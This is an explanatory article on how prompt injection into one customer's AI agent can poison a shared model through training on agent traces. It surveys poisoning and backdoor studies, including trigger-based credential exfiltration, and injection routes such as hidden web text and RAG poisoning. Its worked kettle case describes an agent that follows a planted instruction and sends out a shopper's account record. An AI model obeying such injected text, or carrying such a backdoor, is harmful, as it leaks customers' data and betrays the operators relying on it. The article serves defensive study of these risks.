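# How attacks on one customer's AI agent can enter a shared model through training on agent traces

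## How one customer's agent traces become part of a shared model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or an order database, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task. Companies that run agents for many customers often keep records of these sessions and train the next version of the model on them. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, and some of it contains instructions meant for the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. If an agent follows those instructions and the record of that session is used for training, an attack on one customer can change the model that every other customer uses.

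Suppose a shop, tenant A, rents a support agent from a software company. A shopper with a faulty kettle attaches a warranty sheet she found online. The sheet contains a false instruction telling AI agents that, for every refund, they must send the shopper's account record to an outside address for verification. The agent reads the sheet, sends the record, and then issues the refund correctly. The shop sees a closed ticket. The software company keeps the session because it ended well, removes the names, and trains its shared model on it and similar sessions. Some weeks later, a travel agency, tenant B, receives the updated model. If B's agent then reads a document with a similar instruction, it is more likely to send out a customer's record than it was before the update.

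The case is invented, and no experiment found so far runs all of it between real customers, but the data flow it depends on is ordinary. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, trains its own models on logs of Fin's live conversations. Doyle writes in Intercom's help page *AI model training and fine-tuning* that the training data typically includes the conversation between Fin and the end-user and any articles Fin retrieved to answer it. When Intercom published *Announcing Fin Apex*, about 100% of Fin's English-language chat and email conversations ran on one answering model, and Fin was resolving almost 2 million customer issues a week. Fin has since released a second version of the model, also trained on de-identified past interactions.

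Makers of coding and office software have made similar changes. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April GitHub would train its models on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. A related policy took effect on 17 August 2026 at Atlassian, the maker of Jira and Confluence. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* describe using eligible customers' data to improve AI features for all customers, and The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reported that only the highest-paying customers could opt out. These policies are evidence that a route exists from one customer's data to a shared model, but none of these companies has reported an attack like the one in the kettle case.

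### Tenants, shared models and traces

A tenant is one customer, a person or an organisation, among several whose data should stay separate on a shared service. A shared model serves many tenants with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A provider can keep the files of tenants A and B in different databases, encrypt them with different keys, and still run both tenants on the same weights. Any change that training on A's sessions makes to those weights also changes the model B uses.

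An agent trace is the record of one session. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, count among its contents the instructions, the search queries, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and their outputs, memory operations and the final response. For training, a barer description is enough. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write a trace as a sequence of pairs:

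τ = {(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)}

Here o_i is what the agent observed at step i (a web page, a tool's output, an instruction) and a_i is the action it took next. Most of the text that outsiders wrote is in the observations. The model generates the actions, which is why developers want to train on them. A hijacked trace is one in which the agent carried out an injected instruction, so an observation containing hostile text is followed by the action the attacker wanted.

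Logs do not always record who wrote what. AgentTune, a software library for building and training agents, stores a human's message under the same label as a response from the environment, so in training a human correction looks like any other observation. *AgentTune* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a limitation of the library's format. For example, a shop employee's correction would carry the same label as a paragraph from a stranger's web page.

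The kettle case is an attack on integrity, because the attacker's text enters through tenant A and changes what the model does for tenant B. A leak is a different danger, in which A's secrets appear in B's session. The de-identification and cross-customer exposure tests that Doyle describes mainly address leaks.

### Session, memory, weights

An ordinary prompt injection lasts only while the hostile text is in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to choose its next word. The effect ends when the session closes. The attacker can leave the warranty sheet online to attack the next agent that opens it, but each session is a new attempt against an unchanged model.

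Some agents also keep notes between sessions. One of AgentTune's strategies saves the observation from every step as a memory item and recalls the most relevant items when a new task begins, so a hostile passage could be stored and recalled in a later task. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory item can cause an action even though it supports no true conclusion. The damage is still fairly contained, because the item sits in a database where an operator can find and delete it. How many agents it can affect depends on whether AgentTune's memory is set to be private to one agent or shared among several.

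Once a model has been trained on a hijacked trace, its weights contain no separate item that the provider can delete. Boisvert and colleagues distinguish their attack from a one-off injection by its persistence through the training pipeline. The agent that collects the traces encounters the hostile text once, but the model trained on those traces becomes systematically more likely to obey similar text later. The provider can go back to an earlier version of the model, or retrain it without the bad traces if it knows which ones they were. The Stack reported that Atlassian has promised to retrain models for privacy reasons after a customer opts out. An opt-out request identifies the customer whose data must be removed, but the provider gets no such notice when a trace has been hijacked.

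### Three ways a trace changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning treats the trace as a demonstration. For each of the agent's tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), training raises the probability that the model would produce it, given everything that came before. The only judgement involved is the decision to keep the trace. In AgentTune, one complete session log becomes one training row. If the kettle session is in the dataset, the model is trained to imitate the step in which the agent sent the record away, just as it is trained to imitate the refund.

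Preference tuning works on comparisons. The developer takes two responses to the same context x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and pushes the model towards the first. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the model raises y⁺, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises y⁻. Everything then hangs on who did the preferring. Among the data that GitHub may collect are the outputs that users accepted or modified and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is the raw material for such pairs, although GitHub's announcement does not name a training method.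 In the kettle case the shopper would probably click thumbs up. She got her refund, and nothing on her screen told her about the other tool call.

Reinforcement learning trains on scores instead of demonstrations. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular version, the model makes several attempts at one task, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used 16 attempts per task and a checker that gave only pass or fail. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failing one about −0.6. In basic GRPO, that weight applies to every token the model wrote in the attempt. If one of the four passing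 attempts also sent a record to a stranger, training reinforces that action with the same +1.7 weight, because the checker scored only the refund.

GRPO needs fresh attempts from the current model, so a stored customer session cannot be used directly as an attempt. It can still supply the task or the documents the agent reads during an attempt. Products that learn from live use score real sessions as they happen, so those sessions can serve as the fresh attempts. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks also does not reliably fix a model that supervised fine-tuning has already corrupted. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it with a reward for task completion alone, the malicious behaviour remained almost unchanged.

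### What masking stops

More than half of a trace can be text that the model did not write. Training on all of it would teach the model to produce web pages and database rows as well as actions, so developers usually switch off the loss on those parts. With a mask, the supervised loss is

L = −Σ_t m_t · log p(token_t | context)

where the context is everything before position t, and m_t is 1 on the agent's own tokens and 0 on what it read. A token with m_t = 0 adds nothing to the loss, however badly the model would have predicted it.

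Developers adopted the mask for reasons unrelated to security. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of model training, warns that a model trained to predict tool outputs learns to invent them instead of calling the tool, and that no dashboard shows the fault because the loss keeps falling. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, masks the returned rows so that the model does not memorise them.

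Masking observations from the loss is a convention, and some researchers have reason to drop it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept observations in the loss when training on synthetic terminal sessions, where they made up about 45% of the tokens. After the same reinforcement learning, their smaller model solved 7.2% of the tasks in a terminal benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 5.6% for the version trained with the usual mask. They used no customer data, but a provider that used this method on customers' traces would train its model to reproduce whatever those customers' agents had read, including any hostile passages.

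With the mask on, the model does not learn to write the warranty sheet. It can still learn to obey it. Say the hostile passage is 300 tokens long and the agent's response is one tool call that sends the record away. The 300 tokens have m_t = 0 and drop out. What remains of that step is

−log p(send the record | refund request, hostile passage)

and the passage is still there, to the right of the bar. If the model gave the call a probability of 10% before training, the step contributes 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 50% it contributes 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the model from the first state towards the second, and the quantity it has raised is the probability of sending the record *when that passage is in view*. *ReToolSQL* is explicit that masked observations must stay visible to the model, since later steps depend on them. An agent that could not condition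 its actions on what it read would be useless. The mask has no way to tell a useful dependence on a document from a harmful one.

Removing the hostile passage from the trace but keeping the action would, if anything, be worse. The loss for that step would then be −log p(send the record | refund request), which would train the model to send records in response to a refund request alone. AgentTune's loss also gives tool calls twice the weight of ordinary text, because a malformed call does more harm than imprecise prose, and a hijacked call would get the same double weight.

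Experiments in *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) support this argument. The researchers used a training objective that covers only the agent's thoughts and actions, with the observations as context. They poisoned traces from a shopping task so that whenever Adidas products appeared in the search results, the agent picked them without weighing the alternatives. The trigger was in an observation, where the objective applies no loss, and not in the user's request. They found agents highly vulnerable to this family of attacks. However, their attacker edited the training data directly, which is a stronger position than planting a document and waiting.

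Boisvert and colleagues came closer to the kettle case by letting injected text hijack the agent that collected the traces. Their student model followed the injected instructions in 17% of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark before training, and in 100% after training on a set that included the hijacked traces. They tested it with the same injected text that had appeared in training, so we can infer little about differently worded text. This limitation matters a lot for tenant B because the weights do harm only when something close enough to the trigger appears in B's own sessions. The attacker has to place the text there too, or choose a trigger as common as a brand name.

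### The conditions that must all hold

For an attack to travel from A to B, six things have to go right for the attacker.

The hostile text first has to reach an agent, and the agent then has to comply. Providers use detectors to try to reduce compliance, but these do badly when the attack looks like normal business. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test of two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on 8,400 emails, some asserting authority over the agent and others neutral. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

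The session must also be eligible for training. Intercom excludes customers who have opted out, and it automatically excludes trial accounts, workspaces hosted in the EU or Australia, customers with a signed BAA (the contract that US law requires for health data), and customers on negotiated contracts from before September 2025. GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise customers. These rules exist for legal and commercial reasons, but they also affect whether an attacker has to pay. An attacker can contribute hostile sessions to Copilot's training from a free account. Because Intercom excludes trial accounts, a hostile tenant has to pay to contribute sessions to Fin's training, but a member of the public can contribute them for free by chatting with an honest tenant's agent.

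Next, the trace must pass the provider's filters and get a favourable label. A filter that keeps sessions with completed tasks will keep the kettle session. De-identification might happen to remove the attacker's address along with the shopper's, but an instruction to send data somewhere contains no personal details and would probably survive. The training data must then contain enough copies of the attack to change the model's behaviour. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, attacks began to have a measurable effect at 80 to 225 poisoned samples, depending on the benchmark. Finally, the provider has to deploy the updated model to tenant B, whose agent must have a tool that can carry out the attack.

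The rates for the first four conditions are multiplied together. The rates below are invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic. The middle column covers a million sessions across all tenants, 0.1% of which encounter hostile text. The right-hand column covers 10,000 sessions run by one hostile tenant, which feeds hostile text to its own agent in every session.

| Step (all rates invented) | All tenants | One hostile tenant |
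|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Exposed (0.1% or 100%) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hijacked (10%) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Eligible for training (50%) | 50 | 500 |
| Accepted by filters and labels (40%) | 20 | 200 |

The whole customer base yields 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 hijacked traces, while a single hostile customer with a hundredth of the traffic yields 10,000 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200. The single customer yields ten times as many because its exposure rate is 1,000 times higher, which more than offsets its lower traffic. Its exposure is higher because a hostile tenant chooses what its agent reads, whereas an outside attacker depends on agents coming across the planted text.

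The multiplication is valid only if each rate refers to the traces that survived the step before. The 40%, for instance, has to be the acceptance rate among hijacked, eligible traces, not among traces in general. A good filter would accept hijacked traces much less often than traces in general, but a filter that rewards finished tasks might not. Eligibility also applies to a tenant's whole account, so the hostile tenant contributes either 400 traces or none, and 200 is the average. An attacker who reads the provider's published terms can make sure their account is in the training programme.

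The product leaves out the sessions in which the agent resisted the attack. In the middle column, the agent read the hostile text and ignored it in 900 of the 1,000 exposed sessions. If these sessions pass the later steps at the same rates, 180 of them reach the training set, each demonstrating the right response to the text that the 20 hijacked traces teach the model to obey. This favorable nine-to-one ratio may mean that ordinary traffic partly protects itself, although none of the experiments above measures this effect. A hostile tenant starts with the same ratio but has some control over it, because it can abandon or badly rate the sessions in which the agent refused and praise the others.

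## Poisoning a model through its users' data and feedback, 2016 to 2025

Developers long regarded users' ratings as fairly safe to train on. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasons in *LLM Hypnosis*. A user of a chat service can ask and vote but cannot write the model's responses, any one person's votes are far outnumbered by everyone else's, and researchers believed that training on preferences mostly changed a model's tone, not its knowledge. Researchers studying poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training data, made similar assumptions. In their studies, the attacker could usually write whole training examples and add them to the dataset, and they often stated the amount of poisoned data needed as a percentage of the dataset. If these assumptions held, a hostile customer of a large service would have little chance of changing the shared model.

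### Tay

The usual first example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. According to Tay's website, "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016). *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) attributed some of the tweets to people who had asked Tay to repeat what they wrote.

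Repeating a sentence on request requires no learning and is closer to a prompt injection that ends with the session. None of these accounts establishes whether users' messages changed Tay's weights, were stored for the bot to use later, or did neither. Tay is therefore poor evidence that strangers can poison a model, though it strongly suggests that some will try if a company invites the public to teach its bot.

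### Attackers who write the training examples

Later attacks on language models are much better documented. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues on instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from requests paired with good responses. As few as 100 poisoned examples made T5, an older language model, treat the attacker's chosen words as negative, but the attacker needed a way to get finished examples into the dataset.

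Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, poisoned preference data. Their attacker wanted a model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen tone, without any trigger. They had another language model rewrite good replies to mention the name in that tone, and labelled most of the rewritten replies as preferred over replies that people had rejected. In other pairs, they ranked replies that mentioned the name in the wrong tone below replies that people had rejected. They added 3,500 such pairs to about 349,000 based on Reddit votes (1%) and, in a separate test, 2,000 pairs to about 44,000 from a dataset of assistant conversations (4.6%).

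The pairs trained a reward model, a model that learns to predict which of two replies people prefer and then scores replies during later training. On the assistant data, a clean reward model scored the attacker's favourable mentions above the original good replies 30.5% of the time, and a poisoned one did so 95.2% of the time. Both were 71.8% accurate on ordinary pairs, so a developer who checked only that number would not have noticed the poisoning. The language model then wrote 32 replies to each prompt and trained on the one the reward model scored highest. In most of the experiments, one round of this doubled how often the language model produced what the attacker wanted.

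Baumgärtner and colleagues found the poisoned pairs hard to detect because they closely resembled the originals. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack. The attack is realistic against a developer who downloads a public preference dataset, but a customer of a chat service cannot write both replies in a pair and label one as preferred.

### Attackers who can only ask and vote

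*LLM Hypnosis*, first posted in July 2025, assumes an attacker who has only a customer's access to the model. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a response y and a vote f. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the response, so the attacker has to get the model to make a false statement before they can plant it through training.

An obvious way is to tell the model to repeat the statement and then upvote the result. This teaches it almost nothing, for a reason that lies in the loss. The main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single rated responses instead of pairs. It minimises the average of

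1 − σ( f · β · [ r(x, y) − z₀(x) ] ), where r(x, y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The vote f is +1 or −1, and z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from its frozen copy on that prompt. The other symbols mean what they mean in DPO. Hillel and colleagues explain that the attack works best where r is near zero. But at the start of training the model and its frozen copy are identical, so r is zero for every response, and the sigmoid contributes the same factor, β/4, whatever the attacker upvoted. The difference between responses must come from the other factor in the gradient, how much log π(y|x) can still change.

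A simplified case makes this concrete. Suppose the prompt leaves the model only two possible replies, the false one with probability p and the true one with probability 1 − p. The model sets p through an internal score s, with p = σ(s), and a small increase in s raises log p at the rate 1 − p. If the model was certain to give the false reply, 1 − p is close to zero and the upvote changes nothing. If the false reply was nearly impossible, an upvote would have a strong effect, but the attacker almost never gets to cast it, because the model almost never writes the reply. The average effect per prompt is the chance of seeing the reply times the effect of upvoting it:

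p × (1 − p)

That is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Downvoting the true reply whenever it appears adds the same amount, so the best value of p is still 0.5.

The attacker gets p near one half by telling the model to flip a coin and give the false reply on heads and the true one on tails, then upvotes the false replies. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the false reply in about 47% of trials, and the much larger GPT-5 did so in 43%. Zephyr-7B, the model used for the main results, included the false reply in 68% of its responses, sometimes with other text around it. In a stronger version, the attacker adds the target question after the coin-flip instruction so that the model connects the false answer with the question itself.

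Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public feedback dataset. No real users took part, and a script assigned the attacker's votes. Before testing the voting attack, they measured an upper limit by letting the attacker insert questions and false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open-ended questions. An attacker who could only vote did less well, and the results varied a lot with the target.

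| Attacker | Target | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes training examples | False claims | 97% | 93% |
| Votes only | Invented animal | 51%, or 65% with the question added (5% before) | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Votes only | False financial news | 80.7% (34% without poison) | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Votes only | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
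| Votes only, DPO instead of KTO | Invented animal | 11% | 5% |

The multiple-choice questions offered two answers, so at 51% the model was choosing the falsehood about as often as the truth, a large increase from 5%. But people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared sentences, and when the researchers asked open-ended questions about the animal or the news, the model answered as it had before the poisoning. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but an ordinary customer is unlikely to supply half of all feedback.

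The code attack did carry over to open requests. In 60% of its solutions, the model switched off the check that a web server's security certificate is valid. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new concept that contradicts what it has learned. If they are right, an attack on an agent would be more like the code attack than the animal one. The support agent in the kettle example can already send a record, so the attacker only needs to make it more likely to do so.

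The researchers call the effect under DPO comparable to KTO's, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51% or 65%, and their wording leaves unclear whether 11% is a rate or a rise over the untrained model. The DPO run suggests that the weakness is not limited to one loss function, but it gives little reason to expect attacks to work equally well under both.

Adding more ordinary feedback did not stop the attack. In the false-news test, 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still gave a success rate of 73%. One account could cast 100 votes in an afternoon. The researchers hypothesize that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while feedback on other topics pushes it in directions unrelated to the target and so cannot cancel them. Real services may filter votes in ways that these experiments on small open models could not test.

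### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As is normal, the larger models were trained on more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

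The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a provider does with traces. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

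The figure of 250 applies to gibberish, an unusually easy behaviour to teach. The model only has to notice the trigger and stop making sense, without having to pick a tool, fill in an address and then finish the customer's task as if nothing had happened. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They did not test whether it survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not determine whether more complex behaviour needs more data, and they named agents as a case to study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same reservation about planting a policy of stealing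 data in a frontier model.

### What the 2026 experiments added

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) later trained a 4-billion-parameter agent model to upload the user's credentials, alongside the tool call the user wanted, whenever the system date was in 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The number of poisoned examples again mattered and their share did not, but more were needed. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that fired on at least 90% of triggered requests, and success became common from about 1,000. Boisvert and colleagues saw effects from far fewer hijacked traces, but they were looking for any measurable change rather than a 90% success rate.

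Clean data helped this attacker hide the backdoor, because a backdoor that fires without its trigger is easy to notice. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger in 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, that was true of only 7 of 27. On a shared service, honest customers would supply the clean examples, so the attacker would not have to.

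Near the threshold, the backdoor's success also depended on chance. With one mix of data, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, yet the backdoor fired on 23% of triggered requests in one and 99.7% in another. A provider could not have told from the loss how well the backdoor worked.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a number of poisoned documents that is ample for one behaviour can be nearly useless for another. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the model into an agent using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO with clean data. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script whenever a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, their largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when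 the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string. They then cut the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, still ten times the number that was enough to make a model produce gibberish. Success fell from 20% in the matching run to 1.4%, though they did only one run at that level.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered even more than the trigger. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, gave the 92.7%, while those that showed an assistant carrying it out gave 3.2%. If a provider trained on agent traces without masking the observations, sentences in a customer's documents could conceivably influence the model's actions in the same way. Hu and colleagues tested only pretraining, where the model sees far more text.

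Some backdoors need far fewer than 250 poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports success rates above 90% from 23 poisoned examples when the target was an adapter (a small add-on to a model's weights) for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 15 or fewer for a 7-billion-parameter model. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across behaviours and models. A misclassification backdoor succeeded at or near 100% of the time in some models but only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, yet that model was the most vulnerable to a backdoor that stopped it refusing harmful requests. A provider therefore cannot treat 250, or any other published count, as a safe limit for its own model.

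### Which of the old beliefs survived

At least in the laboratory, an attacker can poison a model through votes, without access to the dataset. Access still helps a great deal, as the gap between 65% and 97% on the invented animal suggests. None of these experiments attacked a live service.

Attackers turned out not to need a sizeable share of the data to plant behaviours tied to a trigger or a narrow topic, but they still need a lot of it to make the shared model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text at random and found that performance on clean text worsened roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

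It may also survive for attempts to change a model's preferences across the board. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preference pairs must add more of them in proportion to the size of the dataset. Their own result concerns an attacker who flips existing labels in DPO, in a simplified class of models. To reach a chosen target exactly, the attacker must flip at least

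‖g‖ / (2β)

labels, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target, or roughly how hard the honest data pulls the model back. The loss adds up over all honest comparisons. Twice as many comparisons of the same kind therefore pull about twice as hard, and the minimum number of flips about doubles.

This seems to contradict the near-constant counts, but both results can probably be right. Honest comparisons counteract the attack only where the attacker's target would change the model's answer to them. If the attacker wants a different answer only when a rare phrase appears, the attack affects almost no honest comparisons, so adding a million more changes little. This explanation extends a theorem about simple models to large ones, so it is unproven and needs testing.

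If this explanation is right, dilution can still work when the clean data covers the same situation as the attack. The gibberish and *SilentCall* experiments could not show this, because their clean examples did not contain the trigger. Agent traces would be different, because training on sessions in which an agent resisted the hostile text would directly counteract training on the hijacked ones. None of these experiments measured how many hijacked traces it would take to outweigh the sessions in which the agent resisted.

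## How hostile text enters a trace: pages, documents, retrieval and tool descriptions, 2023 to 2026

The number of hijacked traces a provider collects depends on exposure, which is how often agents read hostile text, and compliance, which is how often they then follow its instructions. Most experiments show the agent hostile text every time, so they measure only compliance. Exposure depends on how the text reaches the agent. Researchers demonstrated four routes between 2023 and 2025, and each lets different people write into the trace.

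### A trace with its writers marked

The kettle case can illustrate all four routes. Its trace has eleven parts, not counting the short confirmations that tools return.

| Part | Content | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions on how to handle refunds | The software company and shop A |
| 2 | Descriptions of the tools the agent may use | The software company, and outside makers of any add-on tools |
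| 3 | Request for a refund on a faulty kettle, with a warranty sheet attached | The shopper |
| 4 | Call: read the attachment | The model |
| 5 | The warranty sheet: ordinary terms, plus a false instruction to send the account record to an outside address | A stranger |
| 6 | Call: look up the order | The model |
| 7 | Order record: £40 paid, £40 refund approved | Shop A's database |
| 8 | Call: send the account record to the outside address | The model, following part 5 |
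| 9 | Call: refund £40 | The model |
| 10 | Reply to the shopper | The model |
| 11 | Outcome: ticket closed, thumbs up | The ticket system and the shopper |

The shopper delivered part 5 but did not write it. A log that credits attachments to whoever uploaded them would name the wrong author.

If the agent refuses the instruction, the trace has no part 8. Part 5 stays in the trace whether or not the reply in part 10 mentions the attempt. Some systems check each tool call before running it. If a check blocks part 8, no data leaves the shop, but the trace still contains the model's attempted call, followed by an error message.

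The stranger could also mislead the agent without giving it a command. Suppose the sheet falsely claims that refunds for faulty goods include £15 for return postage. The agent then refunds £55 in part 9, and part 8 never happens. A legitimate refund would need every call in the trace, and only the amount is wrong.

### Web pages and messages

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could leave instructions where an application would fetch them. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected it even when the user could not see them. An attacker could also email instructions to an inbox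 that an assistant reads, or put them in a public code repository. These attacks work because the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched text into one context, and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow.

Website operators write most of this text themselves. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) traced 80.6% of the injections they found in a large web archive to the site's operator, 17.6% to people who supply content to a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% to comments and similar posts.

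The agent reads the page partway through a session, and the text appears in the trace directly after the call that fetched it, as in part 5. An agent that obeys planted instructions leaves a call unrelated to the task, but the attack may be harder to recognise if the agent instead believes a planted claim. Greshake and colleagues found that a model could run further searches for evidence to support such a claim, and in a trace those searches would look like careful research.

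An attacker's message can be labelled as the user's. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can use its owner's email, files and chat accounts. OpenClaw passed group-chat messages to the model under the label "user", while tool results had a separate label. Anyone in the group could mention the agent, and their words would reach the model as if the owner had typed them, even from an account that OpenClaw did not allow to message it directly. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded with each of the five models tested. In a trace from such a system, the attacker's text would appear in part 3, attributed to the customer. AgentTune's format has the opposite fault because it groups a human's corrections with text from the environment.

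### Documents with text hidden from people

An attacker can choose the target more narrowly with a document. A supplier can put an instruction in an invoice, or a job applicant can put one in a CV, and the agent reads it when opening the file. If a person forwards the document, the attacker has a reason to hide the instruction from that person.

The best measurements of hidden text come from web pages. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as code comments. Of the injections in ordinary page elements that the researchers could still load and check, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The most common ways to hide text were to give it nearly the same colour as its background, put it behind another element, put it outside the visible area or make it very small.

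These methods hide text from people but not from software that converts a page to plain text before the model reads it. The conversion discards colour, size and position, so a hidden sentence looks like any other. Khodayari and colleagues tested this by giving 13 models the same 100 injections in four formats and asking for a summary of the page. The models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs on plain text and in 1.1% of runs on HTML, the page's code, which still contained clues that the text was hidden. The rate was 0.2% when the models received the complete server response, but this is weak evidence of resistance because over a quarter of those runs failed, as the input was too long for some models.

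They did not test PDFs or word-processor files. Text extraction would discard the same clues from these files, so a similar effect is likely, but this is an inference. An instruction in a document may not need to be hidden. Zhao and colleagues put openly readable instructions in a to-do file on the agent's machine, in one version as the last item of an otherwise normal checklist. Success ranged from none of 50 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 to 25 of 50 with GLM-5.

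A reviewer who later reads the extracted text in the log will find the hostile passage but no sign that it was white text on a white background. If the log keeps only the original file, a reviewer who opens it sees the same clean page as the shopper, with no apparent source for part 8.

### Documents written to be retrieved

Many agents search a collection of documents instead of opening a particular page. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search system converts the question Q and each stored text T into lists of numbers, and scores how similar they are:

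score(Q, T) = sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(T) )

A retriever passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model. To use this route, an attacker must get a document into the top k, and the document must then change the model's answer.

In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker picks a question and a false answer in advance. In one example, a planted text makes a model name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The planted text must come up in a search for the question and also make the model give the false answer. These requirements can conflict, because a copy of the question would score very highly in the search but mislead no one, while a persuasive false article might never come up. The researchers therefore built each text from two pieces, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means joining them. They wrote I first, so that a model reading it would give the false answer, and then added S to make the whole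 text resemble the question.

The attack succeeded on 97% of the chosen questions in one dataset, with five texts planted per question among about 2.7 million clean ones. The attacker could not see the collection, and could not query the search system or the model. The size of the collection gave little protection because the search keeps only the closest matches. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later version that needs only one planted text per question.

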